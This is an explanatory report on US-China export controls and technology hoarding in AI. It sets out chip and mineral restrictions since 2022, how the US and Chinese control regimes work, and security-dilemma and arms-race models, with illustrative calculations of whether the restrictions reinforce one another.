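# Export Restrictions and Technology Hoarding Between AI Blocs: How Each Side's Controls Can Strengthen the Other's

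## What is restricted, by whom, and what "self-reinforcing" means

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each limits the other's access to the materials, machines and knowledge behind it. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment that makes them. China restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on AI technology. Most of these measures are export controls, which are rules that ban sending goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence to do so. Technology hoarding is a wider term that covers any decision by a government or company to keep technology, data or knowledge from others because of the advantage it gives.

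Some analysts think the restrictions reinforce one another. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an "escalatory spiral" in which each government's controls prompt the other's. If that is right and nothing interrupts the spiral, the two sides will end up with separate technology systems. Whether it is right depends first on what each side needs from the other.

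### The technology stack

AI depends on a chain of industries known as the technology stack. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the stack into eight layers and compares China with a "G7+" group: the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan and the European Union, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. These two groups roughly match what people mean by AI blocs, each made up of a leading power and the countries that rely mainly on its technology. The boundaries between blocs are not exact, and G7+ members do not all have the same policy on China.

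Minerals are at the bottom, and the G7+ depends on China for them. Rhodium Group counts China as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials. China controls about 79% of the production of germanium, which goes into the glass cores of the fibre-optic cable that data centres use in great quantity. It also refines nearly all the dysprosium and terbium used in strong permanent magnets, including those in chipmaking machines. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. This makes the minerals a chokepoint, meaning a product with so few suppliers that a state controlling them can cut others off.

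China also has an advantage in electricity, which it can use to build more data centres but cannot withhold from the United States. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the projected American capacity. However, Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's to do the same computing work.

The dependence reverses for chipmaking tools, where China relies on foreign companies. G7+ companies have a monopoly on electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out chips, and on the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Foreign toolmakers still supply about three quarters of the Chinese market. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China has several hundred older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light,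 and forecasts that they will produce millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. To become a working AI chip, a die also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea together hold roughly 85% of the market for this memory, and Micron of the United States holds the rest. US rules ban the sale of this memory to China.

According to Rhodium Group, the Taiwanese company TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its newest generations of chips as Huawei and its partner SMIC have for the older generation they can make. The American chokepoint depends on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines, so Washington cannot maintain it alone. China makes 40% of the world's older, simpler chips, which cars and robots use by the hundred.

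The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. According to Fortune (2026), it has roughly 85% of the market for the processors that train leading models, and owes much of its dominance to CUDA, the programming software that most AI developers use and would find hard to leave. Computing capacity is also concentrated in the United States, which had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, compared with China's 15%. Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall by remotely renting chips in other countries.

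The two sides are closer in models. According to Rhodium Group, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 is American, and Chinese models are three to fourteen months behind. But Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone may download. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main hosting site, in 2025, compared with 31% for American ones, and American firms now use them for routine work to save money. At the top of the stack, Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in connected devices such as drones and industrial robots, and the G7+ dominant in applications and services.

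So each side holds something the other cannot soon replace. A cycle of restrictions needs this, because a country with nothing to withhold could not respond with restrictions of its own.

### How an export control works

The American system is the older and more elaborate one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs it under the Export Administration Regulations. *Part 734* defines their scope, which covers everything inside the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. An item within that scope does not automatically need an export licence. An American pencil, for example, is covered but can normally be exported without one.

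The duty usually comes from a control list, which describes goods by their technical features. One such feature for AI chips is total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,000. Any threshold gives companies a reason to design products that fall just below it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, describes one example. After the first chip controls, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China until BIS controlled those too.

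Officials judge export licence applications under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they start without that presumption. The policy can matter more than which items are on the control list. In January 2026, JD Supra reports, BIS moved certain advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, after President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in return for a 25% fee to the government. This changed the odds of getting a licence, though the chips still needed one.

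Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. BIS began it in 1997 to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction and later widened the grounds to national security and foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), licence applications for listed buyers most commonly face a presumption of denial, but a listing does not forbid all dealings or automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover such affiliates but then suspended it, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

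Two further rules extend American controls abroad. Under the minimum-content rule, usually called *de minimis*, a foreign product containing controlled American parts stays outside the regulations if those parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few heavily embargoed destinations. For example, if a Japanese firm builds a $10 million machine with $2 million of controlled American components, the American share is 20%. This rule would let the firm ship the machine to China, where the limit is 25%, but not to a country with the 10% limit. Some chipmaking equipment has no minimum, so one American chip inside the machine can be enough to bring it under the regulations.

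The foreign direct product rule goes further and can apply to goods with no American parts. It covers products made directly from specified American technology or software, as well as products of factories whose main equipment was made that way. It usually applies only if the goods are bound for certain countries or customers. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to firms anywhere that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment, so Washington can in effect control chips that never enter the United States.

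CSIS describes China's 2020 Export Control Law as modelled heavily on the American system, and China has most of the same tools. The commerce ministry put 16 American entities on its export control list in April 2025, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it has since suspended the measure and invites licence applications. A separate "unreliable entity list" is harsher than anything in the American Entity List. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) says it bars listed firms from all trade with China and new investment there, though these measures are also suspended. A 2024 notice said that China would in principle not permit exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which is close to a presumption of denial. China has suspended that clause until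 January 27, 2027, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

In October 2025 China also announced a minimum-content rule of its own, for magnets and products containing them. The threshold was 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Rhodium Group doubts that anyone could enforce such a rule at scale, but thinks the threat of selective enforcement might be enough. China suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce that autumn.

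### Bans, refusals and broken partnerships

People often say one country has "cut off" another when no government has acted. An export control binds every firm under the state's jurisdiction, including those that would rather sell, such as Nvidia. A company that withholds its own product decides for itself, and its reasons may have nothing to do with a rival country. Some Chinese developers, for example, have replaced their permissive open-weight licences with ones that require large commercial users to negotiate terms, because free downloads bring in little money. Partnerships can also end because a university closes a joint laboratory or a firm lets a research agreement lapse. Often no export control applied to the exchange, because the American regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research.

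Government restrictions can be hard to distinguish from other acts that limit access. When Anthropic, an American AI developer, abruptly withdrew its model Fable 5 in 2026, Rhodium Group described the event in a single sentence as both the company's shutoff and an "export control shutdown". A user abroad loses access in either case, but anyone counting restrictions has to keep these acts separate. Counting every paid licence and lapsed agreement would make restrictions appear to multiply regardless of what the two governments do.

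### The claimed cycle and its rivals

The claim that restrictions reinforce one another has five links:

1. Restriction: one side bars or limits something the other needs.
2. Loss of trust: the other side concludes that its remaining supplies could go the same way.
3. Higher value of the protected thing: whatever is hard to get becomes worth more, both as an advantage and as a bargaining tool, so its holder guards it more closely.
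4. Substitution: the side that has lost its supply, or fears to, pays for a domestic or otherwise safer replacement, even a worse one.
5. Lower cost of restricting again: with less trade left to lose, either side can impose the next restriction more cheaply.

The fifth link is the least certain. Substitution can make new restrictions easier to impose, because a country that has built its own supply has less to fear from reprisals, and a seller whose customers have already left loses little revenue by banning the sale. But a ban also achieves little once the other side can make the product at home. Much of the case for a cycle depends on which effect is larger.

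"Self-reinforcing" means that each restriction makes further restrictions by either side more likely. A long series of restrictions is not enough to show this, because two simpler explanations can also account for it.

One is retaliation, in which a government answers a restriction to penalize the other side or to get the restriction lifted, and the matter can end there. If retaliation is the full explanation, responses should come soon after the measures that provoked them and end when those measures do, with little lasting effect. The events of summer 2025 partly fit this pattern. China stopped rare-earth exports, the United States restricted EDA software, and in June, as CSIS recounts, each side agreed to relent. But Beijing had meanwhile moved funding to Chinese EDA companies, and it still felt an urgent need to replace the American software after Washington lifted the ban within weeks.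 The fourth link predicts this lasting effect, while retaliation alone does not. This is a single episode, however, and it does not yet show whether the new Chinese software made anyone more willing to impose restrictions again. Evidence against a cycle would be buyers returning to their old suppliers once a control ends and the two governments becoming no quicker to impose the next one.

The other explanation is a common cause. Two powers that both regard AI as decisive for their security might each restrict exports and build up home industries whatever the other did. Controls would then be expected to follow new technical capabilities or changes of government at home, and to come at about the same time with or without provocation. China's policy of leading in every part of the chip supply chain dates from 2014, and CRS dates the American tightening from 2018, so the controls cannot have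 started China's drive for self-reliance. They may have sped it up. CSIS finds that they did, and that they persuaded Chinese companies and institutes that had been lukewarm about giving up American technology. A sharp change of pace right after the other side's move would count against a common cause being the whole explanation.

Dates can mislead, though, because people act on restrictions they expect. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American controls closed that market. Counting only what happened after the ban would miss the largest part of the response.

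On 9 November 2026, both governments extended suspensions of controls on each other's companies. A week later, BIS announced a rule barring companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American AI chips in overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which was to hinder these companies from training advanced models. The quoted text does not mention any Chinese measure. Retaliation alone does not easily explain the rule, since it would predict no new controls while a truce holds. The rule fits independent rivalry. It also fits a cycle, because earlier controls had kept Chinese developers from buying their own chips, which was part of the reason they turned to renting them abroad.

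## Why a precaution by one side looks like a threat to the other

American officials have usually described their export controls as a narrow precaution. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that this meant cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while other trade with China continued. An article in China Daily (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, described the same controls as a warning. It argued that if Washington could deny one country basic technology, it might do the same to any other, and that this fear had led countries around the world to rush to make things at home.

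Both accounts can be sincere. Scholars of international relations have studied such situations for decades, mostly with armies and navies in mind. Their theories explain how a restriction could destroy trust and when it should not.

### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe. The dilemma arises because no higher authority enforces agreements between states, so each has to protect itself. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever British leaders intended.

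Jervis compares the problem to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone would rather have a share of the stag. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself, since otherwise he may get nothing. In the technology version, each side does best if both keep selling to each other. Its second-best outcome is to restrict exports while the other keeps selling, and its third is for both to restrict. Its worst outcome is to stay open alone and rely on a supplier that then cuts it off.

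The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsher game, in which each side's favourite outcome is to restrict while the other stays open. If they play only once, each side should restrict no matter what it expects the other to do, so trust cannot help. People who think a lead in AI will decide future wars may well see the contest this way. Quah (2025) built a model in which national security concerns put countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis adds that if the game repeats indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible and the analysis resembles that of the stag hunt.

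States also have reasons for suspicion that the hunters lack. A government cannot bind its successors, so even a buyer who believes today's promises has to allow for a change of leader or policy. Countries that are not self-sufficient worry about wartime supplies, and Jervis gives this worry as part of the reason Japan expanded into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He also expects leaders to resist growing trade more than its benefits would suggest, because they know that dependence gives others leverage over them.

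Officials can make the dilemma worse by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum weighed the case for a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Officials make the same omission if they compare having export controls only with being the one country without them, and never consider what would happen if neither side had them.

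Another error is to assume that one's own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, an objection from Moscow was evidence of hostile plans. American officials who are sure that their chip controls threaten only the Chinese military could likewise see China's mineral controls as a sign of hostility, and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the American controls.

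### Two models of conflict and their opposite advice

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) describes two ways states can misjudge each other. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats for its safety and neglects conciliation, which confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and underestimates how firmly others will resist. It takes offers of compromise as weakness and demands more.

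The models imply opposite policies. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the choice is between carrots and sticks, and often one works while the other makes things worse. If fear drives both governments, suspending controls in the truce of autumn 2025 was a sensible way to reduce it. But if China is set on dominance, Washington may have taught Beijing that threatening to withhold rare earths gets results. A Chinese official who believes the United States wants to keep China down could draw the same lesson about American threats.

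Jervis thought that people who argue over these models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. Intentions are hard to infer from conduct because, as Jervis (2001) notes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Governments therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether they are in a security dilemma.

A long exchange of hostile measures does not prove the spiral model either. One of Jervis's examples is itself an export restriction, the oil embargo that the United States imposed on Japan in 1941 after tension had risen throughout the 1930s. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis concluded that the exchange mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Chip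 and mineral controls could likewise reflect a contest over AI leadership that neither government would give up even if it felt less afraid.

Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders believe their own motives are good and expect others to see that. Threatening acts also attract more attention than cooperative ones. A new ban makes headlines, while an export licence granted on time or a control that officials considered and rejected may go unnoticed. An observer who counts only the bans will think the other side is more hostile than it is.

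But the spiral model does not depend on such mistakes. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article in the journal World Politics, argues that the security dilemma gives the model a rational foundation. States that want only security can fuel competition and damage their relations even when they reason correctly.

The two models also leave out a case between fear and ambition, which Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up expansion if they could be secure, but something other than mistrust prevents them from both being secure. For example, each may feel safe only with a larger army than the other, which is impossible for both. If Washington and Beijing each believe they are safe only while leading in AI, even perfect knowledge of each other's motives would not end the restrictions.

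### Why expected trade can matter more than present trade

Liberal scholars have long argued that trade makes conflict less attractive, since two countries that profit from each other have something to lose. Realists reply that trade makes countries vulnerable, which gives them a reason to fight over supplies. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what leaders expect. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of his book *Economic Interdependence and War*, summarizes his argument. Leaders who expect trade to continue or grow have reason to keep the peace, but those who expect to lose it may turn aggressive, even if trade is still high.

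The present volume of trade can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country imports all its rare earths and would need eight years to open a new mine. If its officials see a 5% chance each year that the supplier cuts it off, the chance of a cutoff within eight years is about one in three. If they put the yearly chance at 25%, it is 90%. Imports today are the same in both cases, but the officials have a much stronger reason to open the mine in the second. A single restriction can raise their estimate this way even if it affects almost none of the goods they buy.

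Copeland describes a "trade-security spiral" in which states that doubt each other's reliability reduce their dependence on each other, and may use the leverage from their remaining trade to do it. In his account, the more dependent state usually makes the aggressive move because it has more to fear from a cutoff. This pattern is hard to apply to AI because each side is the more dependent one in some parts of the technology stack.

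According to a review from the Independent Institute, Copeland argues that the 1972 trade deal between the United States and the Soviet Union raised Moscow's expectations of trade and led it to hold back for a time in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli conflict of 1973. When a domestic scandal kept Washington from delivering the trade, Moscow renewed its support in Vietnam, moved into several African countries and later invaded Afghanistan. On this reading, a failed promise of trade can itself do damage, which would matter for truces built on one-year suspensions.

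Other scholars doubt both the theory's evidence and its novelty. Copeland examined 40 cases of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7% of them. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that every case was a crisis or war, or a period that ended in one. The sample leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, where trade may have helped keep the peace. Fordham also thinks Copeland is wrong to dismiss domestic politics, since the benefits of trade go first to private companies and reach policymakers only through domestic processes.

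Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, questions the distinction between present and future trade. He argues that the trade a government expects to lose by fighting restrains it, whether that trade already exists or would begin later. Fordham likewise sees the theory as a version of the liberal argument. These objections make Copeland's theory less original, but they don't refute its point about expectations, and in a sense they strengthen it. A larger gap is that Copeland set out to explain wars. Restricting exports is far less risky than starting a war, so lower trade expectations might lead to restrictions much sooner than to war.

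### Why dual-use AI makes purposes hard to read

Jervis argues that the strength of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If a state can protect itself with fewer resources than others need to threaten it, it can safely react mildly. If observers can tell the two kinds of measures apart, a state that builds only fortifications shows that it has no plan to invade, and the dilemma nearly disappears.

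Trade has rough equivalents of defensive and offensive weapons. A stockpile or a second supplier protects a buyer without depriving anyone else, while an export ban works by depriving someone. In the AI supply chain, protection is slow and expensive to build, but a ministry can ban a shipment overnight. Jervis says that when defence is too expensive, even states content with the existing order may acquire offensive weapons. Similarly, a country that cannot quickly replace foreign lithography machines may look for exports of its own to withhold.

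AI also does poorly on the second condition because it is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The same cluster of chips can train a shopping assistant one week and simulate a weapon the next. Jervis observes that a new transport line alarms neighbours most when it has no commercial value, since only an army could want it. AI chips have enormous commercial value, so other states can infer little about a buyer's plans from a purchase. Limiting sales to civilian customers does not solve the problem if a customer can later pass the computing power to someone else.

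In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) adds that a country's political economy, as well as the technology itself, affects how easily other states can tell its military uses of a technology from its civilian ones. Kot calls this "dual-use distinguishability". It is lower when the state has enough power over private companies to make them hand over technology, or when the civilian and military industries are so closely connected that advances in one soon reach the other.

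Kot explains why American controls became broader. Since the 1990s, US policy had been to approve dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. This depended on officials believing they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. As Xi Jinping tied more of Chinese society to national security goals, they lost that confidence and moved from controls on particular users to limits on the whole country.

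The shift in turn made the purpose of the American controls harder to judge. The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rules by pointing to China's military use of supercomputers, including for work on nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling". But a rule that denies advanced chips to a whole country to keep them from its army also holds back its hospitals and software companies. Kot quotes a semiconductor expert who said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. A Chinese official could not tell from the rules alone whether the economic damage was a side effect or the aim.

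*Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (Just Security, 2025) describes American export controls as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader instrument of trade policy. If officials will relax a control in exchange for a trade concession or a fee, outsiders have reason to wonder how far security motivated it. But a control that officials are willing to trade away may worry its target less than one they regard as essential.

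Kot's evidence has limits, some of which the thesis acknowledges. It covers a single case, and its contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism may be too simple. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because officials who already regard China as a rival will look harder for military links and find more of them. The argument also applies to the United States, whose AI companies work for its armed forces too.

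### How one restriction can end trust

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, treated trust as a probability: one state's estimate of the chance that another would rather cooperate than exploit it. The example below adapts his approach. All its numbers are illustrations and none is an estimate for the United States or China. Each side chooses whether to stay open or restrict, and its payoff depends on what both do:

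| | Other side stays open | Other side restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay open** | 3 | 0 |
| **Restrict** | 2 | 1 |

These payoffs follow the order of the stag hunt. A trustworthy state has these payoffs and will stay open if it expects the other side to. A hostile state prefers to restrict regardless. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is trustworthy and will stay open. Staying open yields 3 against a trustworthy state and 0 against a hostile one, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Restricting is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so staying open is worthwhile only if the other side is at least as likely to be trustworthy as hostile.

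Suppose a government begins with *p* at 0.6. Staying open is worth 1.8 and restricting is worth 1.6, so it stays open. Before its next decision, it sees the other side impose a restriction. Assume that trustworthy states do this 40% of the time, perhaps to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, and that hostile states do it 90% of the time.

Out of 100 such states, 60 are trustworthy and 24 of those restrict. The other 40 are hostile and 36 of those restrict. That makes 60 states that restrict, of which 24 are trustworthy, so the government should lower its estimate to 0.4:

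*p* after one restriction = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4

Staying open is now worth 1.2 and restricting is worth 1.4, so the government restricts. In 24 of the 100 cases, it does so against a state that also wanted open trade. The government made no error of reasoning in those cases, so a spiral can start without misperception.

The result depends on how much more often hostile states restrict than trustworthy ones. If trustworthy states restricted 80% of the time, one restriction would lower the estimate only to 0.57, and trade would stay open. If both kinds restricted equally often, the estimate would stay at 0.6. An ambiguous restriction therefore need not destroy trust. It does the most harm when hostile states impose such measures much more often, but trustworthy states still impose them often enough for observers to confuse the two. With a starting estimate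 of 0.7, trade would narrowly stay open after one restriction. Restraint is strong evidence of trustworthiness in this example, since only 4 of the 40 states that refrain are hostile, and seeing no restriction would raise the estimate to 0.9.

Once the target has replied with its own restrictions, the first government's reaction depends on whether it understands how its original move looked. If it realizes that a trustworthy state would also have replied this way, it learns little from the reply. But if it thinks its measure was plainly defensive, as Acheson thought of the NATO treaty, it will treat the reply as unprovoked and lower its estimate that the target is trustworthy from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving neither side with enough trust to stay open.

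The example simplifies by sorting states into two fixed kinds, although a government can be afraid and ambitious at once or change after an election. It also treats openness as a single bet, but Jervis notes that states can break a large transaction into small ones, so that each can check the other's conduct and lose little if it cheats. Selling chips in instalments might work this way, though a supplier could not take back chips already delivered.

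### How strongly each side responds

Trust affects whether one restriction leads to another. How far the process goes depends on the size of each response, which Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and physicist, studied in his equations for arms races. He assumed that a country's spending on weapons rises with its rival's spending and with its own grievances, and falls as the cost becomes a burden. A simplified version for technology is:

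*r* = *g* + *k* × (the other side's restrictions)

Here *r* is a side's level of restriction, from 0 for open trade to 1 for complete restriction. *g* is the level it would choose if the other side had no restrictions, which reflects any independent motives, such as protecting home industry or keeping chips from an army. The response strength, *k*, is how much one side's restrictions rise when the other's rise by one unit.

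Let both sides have a *g* of 0.1 and a *k* of 0.5, again only as an illustration. Each starts with restrictions of 0.1. Each then adds half of the other's 0.1, which brings both to 0.15, and the next rounds bring them to 0.175 and 0.1875. The additions keep shrinking, and the two sides approach 0.2. If they are alike and *k* is below 1, the level at which they settle is *g* / (1 − *k*), which rises steeply as *k* approaches 1:

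| Response strength (*k*) | Level at which both settle | Part due to responding | Rounds to get about halfway from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 (complete restriction) | 0.9 | 7 |

So a cycle can reinforce itself and still stop well short of complete separation. When *k* is 1 or more, restrictions rise until nothing remains to restrict. Jervis describes the milder case for weapons. Where defence has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the move that prompted it, and the two sides reach a stable balance. He thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when states believed in the power of attack and reacted sharply to each other's defence budgets in setting their own.

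The last column of the table shows that when *k* is high, restrictions keep rising for many rounds even if they will eventually level off. An observer therefore cannot tell from several years of escalation whether restrictions will level off.

The present level of restriction cannot prove that a cycle exists. In the equation, two sides with a *g* of 0.1 and a *k* of 0.8 settle at 0.5, but so do two sides with a *g* of 0.5 and a *k* of zero, which ignore each other and restrict for their own reasons, as in the common-cause explanation. Looking for cases where only one side's motives change is a better test than counting restrictions. If one side's *g* rises by 0.1, the other side's restrictions eventually rise by about 0.22 when *k* is 0.8, and do not rise at all when *k* is zero.

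The two sides need not respond equally. If one has a *k* of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and both have a *g* of 0.1, they settle at about 0.26 and 0.18. A government that reacts weakly can therefore hold down the restrictions of one that reacts strongly, at least if the second is acting out of fear. The deterrence model predicts the reverse, because an aggressive state would raise its restrictions when it met little resistance. Richardson's equation does not account for that, or for a government that imposes a control to trade it away. It also treats very different measures, such as a ban on lithography machines and a ban on magnets, as amounts of the same thing. It omits companies and third countries, although countries caught between two powerful suppliers are central to the model of the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger.

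The most important simplification is that *k* stays the same. In practice it could rise as substitution leaves a government with less to fear from reprisals. Suppose, for illustration, that neither side's motives change and *k* is 0.9 − 0.5 × *d*, where *d* is each side's dependence on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *d* at 0.8, *k* is 0.5 and restrictions settle at 0.2. If both sides build substitutes until *d* falls to 0.2, *k* rises to 0.8 and restrictions settle at 0.5. With no dependence left, *k* is 0.9 and restriction becomes complete.

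But substitution could also calm the two sides. Jervis argues that states cooperate most easily when being cheated would harm them little and a general breakdown would harm them a lot. Self-sufficiency reduces both harms. A country with its own chip industry can wait to see what an ambiguous foreign rule means, because it could survive the rule even under the worst interpretation. But it also has less to lose from ending the relationship.

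In the trust example, a government stays open only if it puts the chance that the other side is trustworthy at 0.5 or higher. If domestic production raises the payoff from mutual restriction from 1 to 1.5, that threshold rises to 0.6. If production instead raises the payoff from being open alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. If it does both, the two effects cancel and the threshold stays at 0.5.

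## Chips and minerals: how each restriction was answered

In Richardson's equation, much depends on how strongly each government responds to the other. The restrictions since 2022 give some idea of this, but only if they are separated by what prompted them. Some were replies to a measure by the other side. Others were repairs that closed a loophole in a government's own earlier rule, and a few were moves a government had planned for its own reasons. Only the replies are direct evidence that one government reacts to the other.

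### The first rounds, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, as well as equipment for making advanced chips there. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips. The Commerce Department cited China's military supercomputers as a reason for the rules, which were planned rather than a response to a new Chinese restriction.

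China's first formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. It took no action on minerals until 3 July 2023, almost nine months after the American rules, when the commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Chinese officials denied targeting any country, but the timing suggests a response, perhaps to the Netherlands rather than the United States. The Dutch government had announced limits on exports of lithography machines three days earlier.

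The next American package, in October 2023, revised the 2022 rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the changes as closing loopholes and mentions press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. The 2022 rules had covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could escape them by slowing the links. BIS dropped the link test and set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP). It also limited processing power per square millimetre, because a customer could otherwise buy several small chips to do the work of a large one.

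Three days later China announced tighter licensing for graphite, which battery makers use. Again, no official tied the measure to the American one. That December, China also added its methods for extracting and separating rare earths to a list of technologies that companies may not export, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The list exists to protect China's technological lead, so the addition looks more like a planned move than a reply.

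On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also brought more equipment made outside the United States under American rules. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Unlike the 2023 licences, which applied to buyers everywhere, this notice named only the United States. According to Global Times, it also covered superhard materials and ordered stricter checks on who was buying graphite and why.

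China's replies had become faster and harsher. The delay fell from nine months to three days and then to one, and China moved from a licence requirement to a ban. This could reflect a rising response strength, but it could also reflect better legal preparation. China's new regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the ban. Once a ministry has its powers and product lists ready, it can respond overnight instead of taking months, even if it is no more hostile than before.

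### Why minerals give China a chokepoint

China's leverage comes partly from its dominance in refining and partly from the trouble manufacturers have doing without the metals, even though they need very little of each. A chipmaking machine worth millions of dollars can depend on a material that accounts for a tiny part of its cost. Dysprosium, for example, helps magnets stay strong in the heat of lithography machines and ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. Compounds of yttrium, another rare earth, line the chambers where plasma etches circuits and protect the chamber walls from corrosion.

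Sales of gallium and germanium are also too small to attract much investment from competitors, especially if China could lower its prices as soon as a rival plant opened. Producers cannot simply open a mine for either metal, because most gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium and much germanium comes from processing zinc.

China has also tried to withhold what other countries would need to replace its supply. Its October 2025 rules covered more than 20 kinds of equipment and components for mining, refining and magnet-making, as well as the related technical knowledge. According to Geopolitechs, joint research, employment and consulting could count as exports of that knowledge under the rules. The United States similarly controls chipmaking machines as well as chips, so both countries protect their chokepoints by making substitutes harder to build.

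### Minerals and chip software in the trade war of 2025

In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued two more chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the rule.

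The other rule addressed a failure of existing controls. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix that American rules should have kept out of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip they made for a customer was a restricted AI chip unless they had grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the extra checks as a way to help factories comply with existing controls.

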